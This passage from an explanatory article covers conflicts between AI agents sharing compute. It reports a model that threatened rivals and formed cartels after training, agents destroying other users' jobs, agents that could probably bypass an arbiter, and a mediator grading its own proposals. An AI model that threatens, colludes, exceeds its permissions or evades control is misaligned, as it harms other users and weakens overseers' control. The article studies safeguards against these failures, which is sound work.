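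Training agents to resist one another can also cause problems. Anderson reports that after Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, the model began to threaten rivals and form cartels in a business simulation. Anthropic attributed this partly to that training and partly to training on business tasks. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left out both kinds of training.

Narrower access would have prevented most of the lockouts but not Amazon's outage. Each Enactor needed permission to change addresses and delete old plans to do its work, and Anthropic's agents needed permission to submit jobs to the queue. These actions were harmful only because of what others were doing at the time. An arbiter therefore has to check the current state of the resource as well as the component's permissions.

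In *LeaseGuard*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a fixed program that must check each agent's action before it takes effect. The program keeps a lease for every protected resource, which names the job using it and includes a way to check that the job is still healthy. If an action would harm another healthy job, the program limits it, offers an alternative, makes the agent wait or refuses, unless there is a single-use permit for that particular action. The researchers compared the program with other safeguards in 60 conflicts, using two models.

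| Safeguard | Agent harmed the existing job | Both jobs succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 11% |
| Instruction to protect existing jobs | 73% | 22% |
| Ban on destructive types of command | 0% | 11% |
| Lock that admits one request at a time | 88% | 11% |
| LeaseGuard | 0% | 92% |

The lock made no difference because it controlled the order of the actions but not whether an agent had the right to displace somebody else's job. Amazon's protection against simultaneous updates failed for the same reason. The ban protected existing jobs but also blocked most new ones. LeaseGuard mostly avoided this by offering alternatives, such as a different port or a temporary folder. Agents completed 73 of the 81 tasks that required trying an alternative.

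The test is encouraging, but it used only tiny models, with 0.6 and 2 billion parameters, which chose from a fixed list of actions. An agent with direct control of the machine could bypass the program, as the agents in the server experiment probably could have.

Leases can also expire while the job holding them is still healthy. In a separate test by Zhu and colleagues, a healthy job failed to renew its lease, and the program then let another agent destroy it. The same kind of expiry happened on a large scale in Amazon's outage, when the database failed and the leases on healthy servers ran out. The virtual machines already on those servers kept running, because an expired lease only stopped new ones from starting. That rule is safer for AI agents too. When a lease expires, the arbiter should check whether the job is alive before letting anyone remove it.

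LeaseGuard can protect a running job, but it can't choose between incompatible orders. Huang and colleagues, who also ran the race for compute, tested whether a mediator could help. Three agents with conflicting cultural rules had to plan a festival together. For example, one wanted a large performance at midday, when another required complete silence. A fourth agent summarised their positions and scored their progress towards agreement from 0 to 10.

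When the fourth agent, the mediator, only summarised, one of three runs occasionally reached the target of 8, and the other two stayed near 5. When it also proposed compromises, such as moving the performance, all three runs passed 8 within a few rounds and stayed above it. The difference is large for such a small change, but there were only three runs of each kind. The mediator also scored its own success, and may have scored its own proposals too highly.

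A mediator finds a plan that everyone can accept. A festival has many hours to divide, but the three agents on the server had nothing to divide. They could agree to stop fighting, but only someone with authority over all three users could properly withdraw two of the orders.
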